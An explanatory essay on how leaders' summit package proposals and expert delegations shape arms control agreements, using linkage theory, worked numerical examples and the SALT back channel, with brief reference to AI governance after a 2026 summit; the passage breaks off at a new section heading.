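# Leaders' Package Proposals and Expert Negotiation in Arms Control and AI Governance

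## What is a summit-level package proposal, and how are arms control agreements normally negotiated?

A summit-level package proposal is a set of linked offers that one head of government makes to another, who must accept or reject it as a whole. Arms control negotiations rarely start that way. Delegations of diplomats, military officers, lawyers and scientists usually do the bargaining, under instructions from their governments (diplomats call these working-level talks). Presidents mostly set a direction at the start and sign at the end. Still, leaders have gone around or ahead of their delegations often enough since the 1960s to leave a record of the results, and that record is now useful outside nuclear weapons. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump said the two had agreed that guardrails for artificial intelligence were good, according to The Korea Times'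 *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Somebody would have to turn such an understanding into terms that each country could check.

Leaders can leave their negotiators a lot of work. On 6 July 2009, US President Barack Obama and Russian President Dmitry Medvedev signed an outline in Moscow for a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The White House's *The Joint Understanding for The Start Follow On Treaty* (2009) has ten short points. A treaty needs specific limits, but the outline gives only ranges of 500 to 1,100 missiles and bombers and 1,500 to 1,675 warheads for each country. It has little more than headings on how to calculate those totals, what the terms mean and who may inspect what, and the presidents told their negotiators to fill in the details.

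That took nine months. The two presidents signed the finished treaty, New START, in Prague on 8 April 2010. It allowed each side 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. At a Brookings (2010) panel the following month, a speaker pointed out that the treaty itself took up only the first 17 pages of the complete document. The rest was protocol and annexes, which Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty* explains are as binding as the articles.

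Experts had already been working for about three months when Obama and Medvedev signed the outline in July 2009, because the presidents' *Joint Statement* that April had directed negotiators to report by July. They could also borrow from an older treaty, START I. The July text is an example of a framework agreement, a short statement of principles or numbers that experts must turn into a treaty.

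### The weapons and their names

Strategic weapons are the land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers that the United States and Russia can use to strike each other's homeland. Intermediate-range missiles have a range of roughly 1,000 to 5,500 kilometres. From Soviet territory they could hit Bonn or Paris but not Washington, while American ones in West Germany could reach well into the Soviet Union. The two governments therefore argued for years over whether to include these missiles in the same negotiation as strategic weapons.

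A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle that fires a missile, and a warhead is the explosive device the missile delivers. The distinction became important when engineers learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at its own target, an arrangement known as MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). The Soviet SS-18 carried up to ten warheads. A limit on launchers, which satellites can count fairly well, is therefore a poor guide to how many warheads a country could deliver. New START has separate limits for launchers and warheads.

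Missile defence means shooting down incoming missiles, and it has caused more trouble between negotiators than almost any offensive weapon. If one country could strike first and then intercept whatever its weakened opponent fired back, the opponent would want more missiles to be sure that some got through. To prevent this, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory and, on its usual reading, from developing or testing defences based in space. On 23 March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to build such a defence. Hunt and Reynolds, in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, describe how Reagan presented it as the prelude to a world without nuclear weapons, while Moscow saw it as an alarming new turn in the arms race. Two years later Mikhail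 Gorbachev proposed halving both nuclear arsenals if the United States gave up SDI. His proposal was an example of linkage, which means making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another.

### The normal route to a treaty

Arms control negotiations begin within a government, among its ministries. In the United States, the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Staff and the intelligence agencies all have a stake, as did a separate Arms Control and Disarmament Agency for 38 years. The National Security Council, the president's coordinating staff, is responsible for getting them to agree on one position, a role that Brookings (2016) describes as central. By law, the Secretary of State has primary responsibility for the negotiations themselves, under the president's direction (OpenJurist, *22 USC 2574*).

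Most of what a government says in an arms negotiation never reaches the president. In the summer of 1988, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union were about to review the ABM Treaty, and an interagency group sent the White House draft instructions for the American delegation, along with the speeches it would give and the communiqué it hoped to issue. Brackets in the drafts marked where the agencies disagreed. *Memorandum From William Heiser, William Tobey, and Robert Linhard* recommended to Colin Powell, the national security adviser, how to settle each disagreement, and Powell approved. The instructions then went to Reagan for signature, but the three officials reasoned that the speeches and communiqué did not warrant his personal attention because they were consistent with the instructions.

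Moscow had its own interagency process. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general who helped draft the Soviet side of two treaties, recalls that groups of agencies called the "Small Five" and "Big Five" formulated policy. According to CNA's *Russian Military Role in US Russian Arms Control* (2024), the Big Five were the senior decision-makers and the Small Five coordinated between agencies. The report finds no comparable process devoted to arms control in Russia today. If that is right, a Russian leader who wanted detailed terms now would have less institutional support for producing them than Gorbachev had.

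Delegations then meet in rounds that last weeks or months, with new instructions for each round. The decisive change comes when they stop presenting positions and start editing a single document. In the talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), the American delegation presented a draft treaty on 4 March 1987 and the Soviet delegation presented its own on 27 April, according to a round-by-round history by the CIA. The American instructions for that spring's round, now in the Reagan Library, made Soviet consent to joint drafting the main objective, ahead of any particular concession. The two sides then produced a joint draft text. In such a text, negotiators leave agreed wording unmarked and put each side's disputed wording in brackets, so the remaining brackets roughly show how far apart the governments still are.

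Clearing disputed text is slow. Dvorkin (2017), in *Remembering Reykjavik*, says that START I, which cut strategic warheads from almost 12,000 on each side to 6,000, took at least five years, and that every page of the draft carried dozens of footnotes recording the two sides' contradictory views. In the same talks, the two governments agreed to halve Soviet throw weight (the payload that missiles can lift) but disagreed about what kind of commitment this should be. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev wanted to record it as a unilateral Soviet statement, while the Americans wanted it in the treaty. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, objected that a statement binding both sides was no longer unilateral. Akhromeyev gave way, and the provision went to a drafting group, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

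Numerical limits also need counting rules, which define how each item counts toward the limit. Without them, a limit has no definite meaning. Under New START, a heavy bomber counts as one warhead although it can carry many more, so a country could comply with the limit of 1,550 warheads and still have more weapons than that ready for use. The negotiators accepted this rule partly because it is hard to check what a bomber would carry on a given day.

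Verification, or checking that each side complies, takes up most of the text of an arms control agreement. In 1987 American officials told the Los Angeles Times that the effort to make checking totally reliable was the main reason the INF text had grown to 200 pages. The treaty proper was to run to about 30. The Los Angeles Times' *Verification* also quotes John Rhinelander, a lawyer, who said the procedures would become almost impossibly cumbersome if negotiators tried to make sure that neither side had a 6,001st warhead. Parties to earlier treaties had tacitly accepted that small violations would not matter militarily. How much certainty to demand is a political choice, and it largely determines how much work the experts have.

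A fixed signing date also puts pressure on negotiators. In the autumn of 1987 the two governments had an INF agreement in principle and were planning a summit at which to sign it. Los Angeles Times' *The Fine Print Remains to Be Worked Out* reported a Soviet spokesman as saying that four of the draft's 16 sections were settled. Edward Rowny, a retired general who advised Reagan, remembered 36 open issues five weeks before the summit and 41 two weeks later, because the Soviet side had added five. He blamed the fixed date for inviting last-minute demands, though he was unsympathetic to Soviet negotiators and the treaty was finished in time. The delegations initialled it on the night of 6 December, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2012), and Reagan and Gorbachev signed it on 8 December. The following year's instructions to the START delegation, also in the Reagan Library, nevertheless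 ruled out negotiating against an artificial deadline.

Under the US Constitution, a president who has signed a treaty still needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify it, a rule that the U.S. Senate's *Advice and Consent* traces to the convention of 1787. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* explains that senators can amend the text before they vote on a resolution of ratification. Even a favourable vote only permits the president to ratify. In 1999 the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, got 48 votes when it needed 67. An American president who proposes a package at a summit therefore cannot deliver it alone, at least if he wants it in treaty form.

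### Proposer, scope and preparation

Who makes a proposal, how many issues it covers, and how well experts have prepared it are separate questions. People who argue about summit diplomacy often conflate them, treating a leader's proposal, a sweeping proposal and an improvised proposal as the same thing.

A proposal on a single issue can come from a leader or from a negotiating delegation. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the planned deployment of new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled its own intermediate-range missiles. In March 1987 his delegation in Geneva presented a draft treaty on the same issue, building on what the two leaders had agreed at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 (Aerospace Corporation, 1987).

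Delegations also negotiate bundles of issues. The White House's *NSDD 256* (1987), a presidential directive for the Geneva talks, has separate instructions on strategic weapons, intermediate-range weapons, and defence and space, all for one set of negotiations that delegations conducted. Gorbachev's January 1986 plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000 was even broader, but he made that offer himself.

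That plan also shows that a proposal can be better prepared than it looks. Akhromeyev's General Staff had drafted it, though many in the West saw it as a propaganda gesture. In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton refer readers to the memoir the marshal wrote with the diplomat Georgy Kornienko. A proposer's experts may also have worked on an offer for months before the other side's experts first see it at the table, as happened to the Americans at Reykjavik. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger tried to prevent such surprises. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Singapore and Reykjavik*, Stephen Sestanovich, who served on Reagan's National Security Council staff, describes their ideal of the "carefully prepared" summit, with only a few details left for the leaders to resolve. Obama and Medvedev's 2009 outline came close to this ideal.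 The leaders signed it, it dealt almost entirely with strategic arms, and experts on both sides had been at work beforehand.

A text can also cover many subjects without being a package. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued at Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 touches on nuclear risks, reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials in international courts. No government publicly made its agreement on one subject conditional on agreement on another, and Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply.

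### The main negotiations, 1963 to 2026

The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) lists most of the agreements below. SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which set ceilings. START stands for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties, which required cuts. The table includes three summits that produced no treaty of their own.

| Agreement or summit | Signed, or leaders met | In force | Ended |
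|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | – |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | – |
| SALT I: ABM Treaty | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 | 13 June 2002 |
| SALT I: Interim Agreement | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 | 3 October 1977 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 3 July 1974 | 11 December 1990 | – |
| Vladivostok summit | 23–24 November 1974 | – | – |
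| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | 28 May 1976 | 11 December 1990 | – |
| SALT II | 18 June 1979 | Never | – |
| Reykjavik summit | 11–12 October 1986 | – | – |
| INF Treaty | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 2 August 2019 |
| START I | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 | 5 December 2009 |
| START II | 3 January 1993 | Never | – |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 24 September 1996 | Not yet | – |
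| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty | 24 May 2002 | 1 June 2003 | 5 February 2011 |
| New START | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | 5 February 2026 |
| Shenzhen summit | 19 November 2026 | – | – |

The end of New START left the American and Russian arsenals without binding caps for the first time in more than half a century. Officials from the two countries discussed new talks in Abu Dhabi that same week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). When reporters asked about an informal deal to keep observing the old limits for six months, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said any extension would have to be formal. American and Russian officials met again in Geneva on 23 February, and the Americans planned to meet Chinese officials the next day, according to a Reuters report relayed by Fakti.bg (2026). Daryl Kimball, head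 of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for such treaties, complained in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that by December there were still no negotiations with Russia or China. He wanted the American, Russian and Chinese leaders to have their senior diplomats and experts work on balanced proposals to cap and reduce the arsenals.

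## When should tying issues together help, and what can leaders do that experts cannot?

A government that makes one agreement depend on another may be proposing a trade, or it may be withholding something the other side wants in order to extract a concession it could not get otherwise. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, thought that most of the publicised linkages of their time were attempts by countries that were strong in one field to use that strength in others. But they also drew on the economics of exchange to argue that linkage can benefit both sides. Two governments may each want something that the other can easily give up, but they will never make the swap if they insist on a balanced bargain within each issue.

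A swap is possible only if both sides would prefer it to no deal. Negotiation theorists call the set of all such deals the zone of possible agreement. Suppose two countries are discussing a ceiling on warheads. One would accept any number from 1,400 to 1,700 and the other any number from 1,600 to 2,000, so the zone runs from 1,600 to 1,700. If the first country would go no higher than 1,500, there would be no zone, and the two could agree on a ceiling only by adding something else to the deal.

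Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treats the list of issues as something negotiators choose. Adding or dropping an issue can create or widen a zone of agreement, but it can also shrink or destroy one. Sometimes it only lets the stronger side take more. Sebenius adds that complexity and unforeseen connections between issues can make negotiators misjudge these effects.

### One example with three issues

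This table uses invented scores for how much better or worse off each side would be than with no agreement. Each side accepts any bundle that gives it a total score above zero.

| Bundle | Side 1 | Side 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +2 | Passes |
| B | −10 | +6 | Side 1 refuses |
| C | +12 | −3 | Side 2 refuses |
| A and B | −6 | +8 | Side 1 refuses |
| A and C | +16 | −1 | Side 2 refuses |
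| B and C | +2 | +3 | Passes |
| A, B and C | +6 | +5 | Passes |

Suppose both sides want issue A, and it passes alone. It fails if negotiators tie it only to B or only to C, but it passes if they tie it to both, and each side ends up better off than with A alone. So bundling can help an issue pass or make it fail, depending on what else is in the bundle.

B and C have to be settled together, but neither depends on A. The two sides could sign A today, trade B for C next year, and end up with the same totals as if they had signed everything at once.

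That changes if C is worth a little less to side 1, say +9. Side 1 then refuses B and C together, because they would leave it at −1. Both sides would still accept all three issues together, at +3 for side 1 and +5 for side 2. But side 1 would get +4 from A alone, so it wants to sign only A, while side 2 has a reason to refuse A until it gets the rest. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (Conconi and Perroni, 2000) uses the term "tie-in" for a requirement that agreements cover several issues. Here side 2 would be using tie-in as leverage, even though both sides prefer the whole package to no agreement. The argument in the 1980s over whether to settle intermediate-range missiles separately was much like this.

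B is also an inefficient concession for side 1 to make in exchange for C, since side 1 loses ten points and side 2 gains only six. Suppose someone found another concession, D, that took seven points from side 1 and gave side 2 seven. A, C and D together would then give side 1 +9 and side 2 +6, which is better for both than A, B and C. Finding D takes people who know in detail what each country's forces can do without, and they are more likely to be in the delegations than at the summit.

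This arithmetic assumes that the value of each issue does not depend on what happens to the others, which is often false for nuclear weapons. A country will dislike a deep cut in its missiles much more if its rival is free to build a missile defence, so it cannot score the cut until it knows whether defences will be limited. A government in that position may insist on linking the two issues because it cannot value them separately, though the other side may see this as a bid for leverage.

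### The cost of having to finish everything

Even when both sides want a package, experts still have to work out the technical details. Suppose that for each of three issues, the experts have a 0.8 chance of agreeing on definitions, counting rules and inspections. If those chances are independent, the chance that they finish all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

With the scores in the table, this is enough that side 1 would now slightly prefer A alone to an all-or-nothing package of A, B and C. A alone has an expected value of 3.2 for side 1 and 1.6 for side 2, while the package is worth about 3.1 (6 × 0.51) and 2.6 (5 × 0.51). Handling A separately and tying only B to C is better for both sides than either option, giving them about 4.5 and 3.5.

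Independence is a strong assumption, however. Governments that agree to let inspectors into one kind of base will find it easier to let them into another, and a spy scandal can stop work on every issue at once. Suppose relations stay good with probability 0.75, and each issue closes with probability 0.95 if they do and 0.35 if they don't. Each issue still has a 0.8 chance overall, but the chance of closing all three rises to 0.65, and side 1 would again prefer the package to A alone.

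The chance of finishing all three issues can also be lower than estimated if the same few lawyers and weapons specialists must do all the work, because time spent on one issue is lost to the others. The chance ranges from 0.4, if no two issues ever fail together, to 0.8, if all three always succeed or fail together. Even in the best case, the all-or-nothing package only matches the arrangement that handles A separately.

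More issues also mean more meetings and more drafting. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, credit Sebenius, as well as Tollison and Willett, with pointing out that linkage raises transaction costs. A practical case for a package therefore has to show that the extra issues make an agreement possible, and that this improvement outweighs the extra ways the negotiation could fail.

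### Trading across ministries

The table scores each side as if it were one person. In practice, side 1's air force might bear the ten-point loss on B, while its finance ministry gets the twelve-point gain on C. The total of +2 then matters only to someone responsible for both the air force and the finance ministry.

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes a leader as playing at two tables at once. Foreign counterparts sit at one, and the legislators, ministries, parties and interest groups whose consent the leader needs at home sit at the other. Putnam calls that consent ratification, whether or not there is a formal vote, and he calls the set of agreements that would win it the win-set. Two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

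Ministries can easily miss the overlap. Putnam argues that the group that cares most about an issue usually takes the most extreme position on it. In the Law of the Sea negotiations, the US Defense Department felt most strongly about sea lanes and the Interior Department about mining the seabed. If each group sets its country's position on its own issue, the resulting package can satisfy every agency, but the other country will almost certainly reject it.

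A voting example from Putnam shows how negotiating instructions can rule out good deals. Suppose 45 per cent of the people whose consent matters want plan X and would rather have nothing than plan Y. Another 45 per cent want Y and would rather have nothing than X. The last 10 per cent prefer Y but would take X over nothing. Either plan would beat no agreement by 55 to 45, so a negotiator could get either one ratified. But if the government votes on its instructions beforehand, Y beats X by 55 to 45, and the delegation is told to get Y. If the other country can accept only X, the talks will fail even though both countries would have ratified X. The delegation must follow its instructions unless the president changes them.

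At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, the leaders of West Germany, the United States and Japan made a trade that their governments would probably not have made otherwise. Helmut Schmidt agreed to extra fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of West German GNP. Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices from controls before 1981, and Takeo Fukuda said Japan would try harder to grow by 7 per cent. Putnam found that a powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus, but he acted reluctant in public and used the summit to overcome opposition from his Finance Ministry, his coalition partner and the central bank.

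Putnam calls one part of this "synergistic linkage". Some Americans who opposed higher oil prices might have accepted them in return for jobs in export industries. Faster growth in Germany would support those jobs, but nobody in Washington could offer that growth without an international deal. The deal created a new domestic option without changing anyone's preferences.

The leaders also kept most of their promises. Germany and Japan enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted on oil, even though the agreement did not sequence the steps to protect them if he backed out. He went ahead in April 1979, with a schedule for raising American oil prices to world levels by October 1981, somewhat later than he had promised. Bonn is good evidence that heads of government can trade concessions across ministries, but much weaker evidence about improvised offers, because officials had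 carefully prepared and negotiated the accord.

The case also comes from economic talks among allies. Putnam uses SALT as an example of talks in which people at home mostly want the same thing but disagree about how much risk of deadlock to accept to get it. An American negotiator is unlikely to hear complaints at home that a treaty cuts Soviet weapons too much. A Soviet leader therefore had few people inside the American system who wanted his proposal for their own reasons, as some Germans had wanted stimulus. Putnam also suspects that foreign pressure changes minds less often in military matters than in economic ones, and is more likely to backfire when it comes from an adversary.

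Arms control divides people at home when a treaty trades one kind of weapon for another, such as sea-based for air-delivered, because a different military service backs each kind. A president's authority seems most useful in these cases. He can ask the navy to accept a loss in return for a Soviet concession that mainly helps the air force, a trade that neither service is likely to volunteer.

Sending the leader can weaken a country's bargaining position, though. Foreigners like to negotiate with a head of government because he has more favours to distribute at home and more goodwill to draw on. For the same reason, Putnam remarks, a country that cared only about getting the best terms might do better to send a clerk, who can always say that the capital would never agree. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least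 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. A president who proposes a package himself can still use the Senate in this way, but he can hardly claim that his own departments would object.

Leaders can also promise what they cannot deliver, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress would not ratify the change. A 1974 law then guaranteed future trade agreements a yes-or-no vote without amendments. Arms control treaties have no such protection, so senators may remove a concession that made the rest of the treaty acceptable to the other country.

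Leaders sometimes block deals that most others would accept. According to Putnam, perhaps 80 per cent of the American public and Senate would have supported the Versailles Treaty in 1919 with certain reservations, and Britain and France could have accepted them, but Woodrow Wilson refused to. A delegation chief with such strong personal views would have received new instructions or been replaced.

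### Agreeing on terms and keeping to them

Two governments that agree on a package still have to keep it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that almost every attempt at cooperation involves two problems in sequence. Governments first bargain over which of several possible agreements to adopt, and then they need a way to deter each other from cheating on it. He models the bargaining as a waiting contest, in which each side holds out for its preferred version until one gives in, and enforcement as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which either side could gain for a while by cheating while the other complied.

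In the simplest version, a side that catches the other cheating stops cooperating for good. Call a country's yearly benefit from the agreement z, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the other country getting 1 − z. Its yearly gain while it cheats undetected is a, and its yearly cost once cooperation has collapsed is c. It discounts future benefits at rate r, and its rival needs time Δ to detect a violation and respond. The country will comply if

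rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

and the agreement holds only if this is true for both countries. Take a discount rate of 10 per cent, with a = 2 and c = 1. If the benefits are split evenly, the agreement can survive a detection lag of up to 6.9 years. If they are split 90 to 10, the limit falls to 4.6 years, because the country with the small share has less to lose by cheating. The inputs are arbitrary, so the number of years means little, but for two equally powerful countries a lopsided deal always needs faster detection than an even one.

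This gives negotiators another reason to bundle. B and C in the table are each lopsided but fairly even together, so bundling them gives each side something to lose if the agreement collapses. However, Fearon's model has only one issue, and a real bundle can include parts that are much harder to check than others. A country that suspects cheating on B may hesitate to give up A and C over uncertain evidence, and the other side may count on that hesitation.

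Leaders depend on experts most for verification. A president can offer to scrap a class of missiles, but he cannot decide how long it would take to detect any that were kept in a warehouse. That depends on satellites, access to factories and what inspectors are allowed to open. If leaders settle a package before anyone has worked this out, they may accept a concession they cannot verify in exchange for one the other side can.

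Fearon expects governments that doubt they can monitor an agreement to discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague for political reasons, use a framework agreement to structure further talks, or not negotiate at all. A short statement of principles from a summit is therefore hard to interpret on the day it appears, whether it concerns warheads or AI training. It may give experts a mandate, or leaders may have signed it because they saw no prospect of a detailed treaty. The American and Russian outline of July 2009 included numbers, and delegations were already at work, both of which were good signs.

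In his model, governments that care more about the future find agreements easier to keep, but they also bargain harder over the terms because they expect to live with them for longer. In one of his examples, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the model's slowest equilibrium, they reach agreement within a year 63 per cent of the time. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the same formula gives 39 per cent. A comprehensive settlement meant to last for decades therefore gives both sides a strong reason to hold out, and agreements with a short fixed life should come more quickly.

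One part of Fearon's model supports using packages. He assumes that only two versions of the agreement are available, so the sides can do little except wait. Bundling adjustable issues would give them many possible compromises. He thinks this may make stand-offs less likely, but that they can still happen, since a country may delay to convince the other that it needs better terms.

### Deadlines and face-to-face judgement

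A summit gives negotiators a deadline. In the three rounds of world trade talks that Fearon examined, deadlines that negotiators set themselves did little to bring out final offers. The key concessions in the Kennedy Round came in May 1967, just before the American government's negotiating authority from Congress expired, and nobody at the table could extend that authority. Leaders can postpone a summit, but doing so embarrasses them, so a summit date is probably more credible than a deadline negotiators set themselves and less credible than a legal expiry. The INF negotiators finished in time for the December 1987 summit, which is consistent with this, but the fixed date also invited late demands.

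Leaders also meet to judge each other's intentions, and a package can help with that even before anyone accepts it. When only one issue is on the table, a government can easily claim that the issue matters enormously. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, modelled threats over two issues and found that states can sometimes show which one matters more to them without sacrificing anything. A plausible reason is that it is harder to fake a ranking than to exaggerate one issue's importance, since a government that puts missile defence first is admitting that something else comes second. An offer to concede one issue in return for another contains such a ranking. In Trager's model, much depends on whether the threatened state seems likely to concede on one issue, on both or on neither.

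An ambassador could deliver the same ranking, but when a leader delivers it, the listener knows that the speaker can act on it. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to see Schmidt, and later explained his political difficulties to the chancellor at length in private. According to Putnam, Carter convinced Schmidt that immediate decontrol of oil prices was politically impossible but that decontrol by 1981 was not. The two politicians were discussing what each could get accepted at home, and a technical delegation would have had little to say about that.

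The same summit gives reason not to trust such impressions too far. Putnam found that the Bonn negotiators were usually wrong about politics in each other's countries, and most American officials did not realise that Schmidt wanted the stimulus he was resisting. Putnam also doubts that Carter fully understood what his own pledge would involve at home. Allies who met often misread each other this badly, so there is little reason to expect rivals to do better over a weekend.

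Leaders also have limited time. *Amateur Hour* (Borda 2019), an undergraduate thesis at Duke University, reviews the scholarship on summits and finds less of it than one might expect. The writers it reviews credit summits with speeding up slow diplomacy and giving leaders direct impressions of each other, but fault them for poor preparation and for crowding presidents' schedules. Borda also notes that many of the harshest critics are former diplomats who resented politicians doing diplomats' work, so their verdicts need some discounting.

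### What studies of linkage and summits have found

The best quantitative evidence on linkage comes from military alliances. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, the political scientist Paul Poast (2012) combined records of failed alliance negotiations with an existing database of alliance treaties. Signed treaties alone would tell us little, because the talks that failed might have used linkage just as often. Many talks did fail, according to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XII-7*, on a later book by Poast. He used matching to compare negotiations that included an offer of trade concessions with otherwise similar ones that did not. Between 1860 and 1945, such offers substantially raised the probability of agreement.

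Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, puts the increase at 36 percentage points, enough to raise a negotiation's chance of success from 40 to 76 per cent. But matching can adjust only for differences that the researcher has measured, and governments do not offer trade concessions at random. They may offer them mostly to partners they already expect to agree with.

The findings also transfer poorly to arms control. Countries negotiating an alliance usually want to cooperate against somebody else, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating about weapons aimed at each other. Most partners will also welcome trade concessions, so Poast tested whether adding something attractive helps to close a deal. Combining several disputed weapons in one package is riskier, because leaders who do so may be adding B without C, in the table's terms. We also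 can't tell from his results whether a monarch, a minister or an ambassador made the offer.

Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, also asked whether linked agreements last. He looked at buffer states, which lie between two countries that are at war or recently were. These are a hard test, because armies are likely to march through a buffer state and other governments are reluctant to commit to defending it. The dissertation reports that buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than those with other alliances, and that their allies less often broke the terms opportunistically. Allies may have had more to lose from betrayal because of the trade ties, as Fearon's model would suggest, or governments may have given trade provisions to the buffer states they already intended to protect. In either case, the studies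 measure loyalty between allies, whereas compliance with a missile limit depends on a rival's ability to see what is in a factory or silo.

Christina Davis (2004) studied linkage in a setting closer to Putnam's, the agricultural negotiations that the United States held with Japan and the European Union between 1970 and 1999. She found more liberalisation when a formal trade round tied farm products to industrial goods. She argues that manufacturers who would have ignored separate farm talks pressed their governments to give way on agriculture because they stood to gain from the wider deal. Arms control has no obvious equivalent to these manufacturers, because the savings from fewer missiles are spread thinly over all taxpayers, while the losses fall on particular military services, contractors and towns.

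No dataset like Poast's exists for summits. Marcus Holmes and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2017) compared two summits that American presidents hosted at Camp David: the 1978 summit that led to peace between Egypt and Israel, and the 2000 summit at which Israeli and Palestinian leaders failed to agree. They argue that empathy between leaders, meaning that each understands the other's position and recognises that the other understands theirs, helps explain why such summits succeed or fail. A comparison of two summits cannot yield an effect size, and these two also differed in their issues, parties and mediator, among other things. Both were about territory and peace terms, and leaders who understand each other well on those subjects may still not know how to settle technical questions such as how to count the warheads on a bomber.

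## What happened when presidents went around or over the negotiators in the SALT talks?

The first SALT talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, and by the end of 1970 they had stalled over whether to limit missile defences and offensive missiles together. The Soviet Union had a small defence around Moscow and was adding long-range missiles quickly. The United States had stopped adding missiles, but it was putting several warheads on many of those it had, and it planned a defence called Safeguard with up to 12 sites. President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, saw Safeguard as their best means of getting Moscow to halt its build-up, so they wanted one deal to cover both defences and offensive missiles. In December 1970 Moscow formally proposed to settle defences first. Garrity and Mahan explain in *Nixon and Arms Control* that some American officials agreed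 because they thought neither side would feel pressure to add missiles once the other's defences were small.

### Kissinger's private channel

On 9 January 1971 Kissinger took an offer to the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin. The United States would accept a separate ABM agreement if the Soviet Union started building no new land-based missile launchers and kept working on a formal limit. Nixon and the Soviet leaders would exchange letters recording the bargain, the SALT delegations would work out the details, and the leaders would sign at a Moscow summit that autumn. Kissinger was using a back channel, a private line between leaders or their aides that the official delegation does not know about. He and Nixon hid it from the secretary of state, William Rogers, the secretary of defence, Melvin Laird, and the head of the American delegation, Gerard Smith. By 10 February Dobrynin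 had confirmed that the Politburo accepted the trade in principle.

The Soviet leaders then turned to their party congress, and before Kissinger and Dobrynin could finish negotiating, the same trade came up in the official talks in Vienna. At a dinner on 4 May, Smith's Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, suggested combining an ABM agreement with some restraint on land-based missiles. The following Sunday he went into detail with Smith during five hours on a boat. His idea was close to Kissinger's, but Smith had never heard of Kissinger's and reported Semenov's to Washington as a new Soviet proposal.

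On 11 May Kissinger complained to Dobrynin by telephone that "apparently our channel is not working properly", according to the transcript in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The rest of the American government believed that Moscow had made a formal offer and would want to answer it. Kissinger could not tell his colleagues that the offer was unauthorised without explaining how he knew. Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to propose anything, that the Soviet delegation knew nothing of the private talks, and that Semenov was well known for talking at length about anything he liked. Kissinger warned that Nixon would take the episode as a personal affront. He asked how Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, would feel if he made a proposal privately and the Americans replied through a subordinate.

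Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst who read the declassified record, doubts that this was an accident. In Arms Control Wonk's *Gerard C. Smith*, he writes that the Kremlin told Semenov about the private talks and that Semenov then looked for a better deal from Smith. Dobrynin denied this at the time, and he may have believed what he was told. Either way, Moscow could compare what two American negotiators would accept, one of whom did not know about the other.

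Kissinger and Dobrynin spent the next week on wording. Kissinger wanted the Soviet letter to commit the two sides to "work on" the missile freeze, instead of the draft's "discuss", and to include the word "simultaneously". Dobrynin answered that going back to the Politburo would take two weeks and that simultaneity was already implied. Kissinger settled for recording the American understanding in memoranda, and Nixon reluctantly went along. On 20 May the two governments announced that they would concentrate that year on an ABM agreement, and that "together with concluding an agreement to limit ABMs, they will agree on certain measures" to limit offensive weapons.

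Within days the Soviet delegation in Vienna said it would turn to the freeze only after the ABM agreement was fully negotiated, and that the leaders could then conclude both at once. Kissinger saw this as a ploy to separate the two agreements. But the announcement did not rule out this sequence, and neither did Dobrynin's assurance, which covered when the agreements would be concluded, not the order of the talks. The delegations also disagreed about when the freeze would start, how far each side could modernise its missiles, how many defence sites each could have, and whether the freeze covered submarines, and they needed another year to reach agreement.

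### The missiles Kissinger left out

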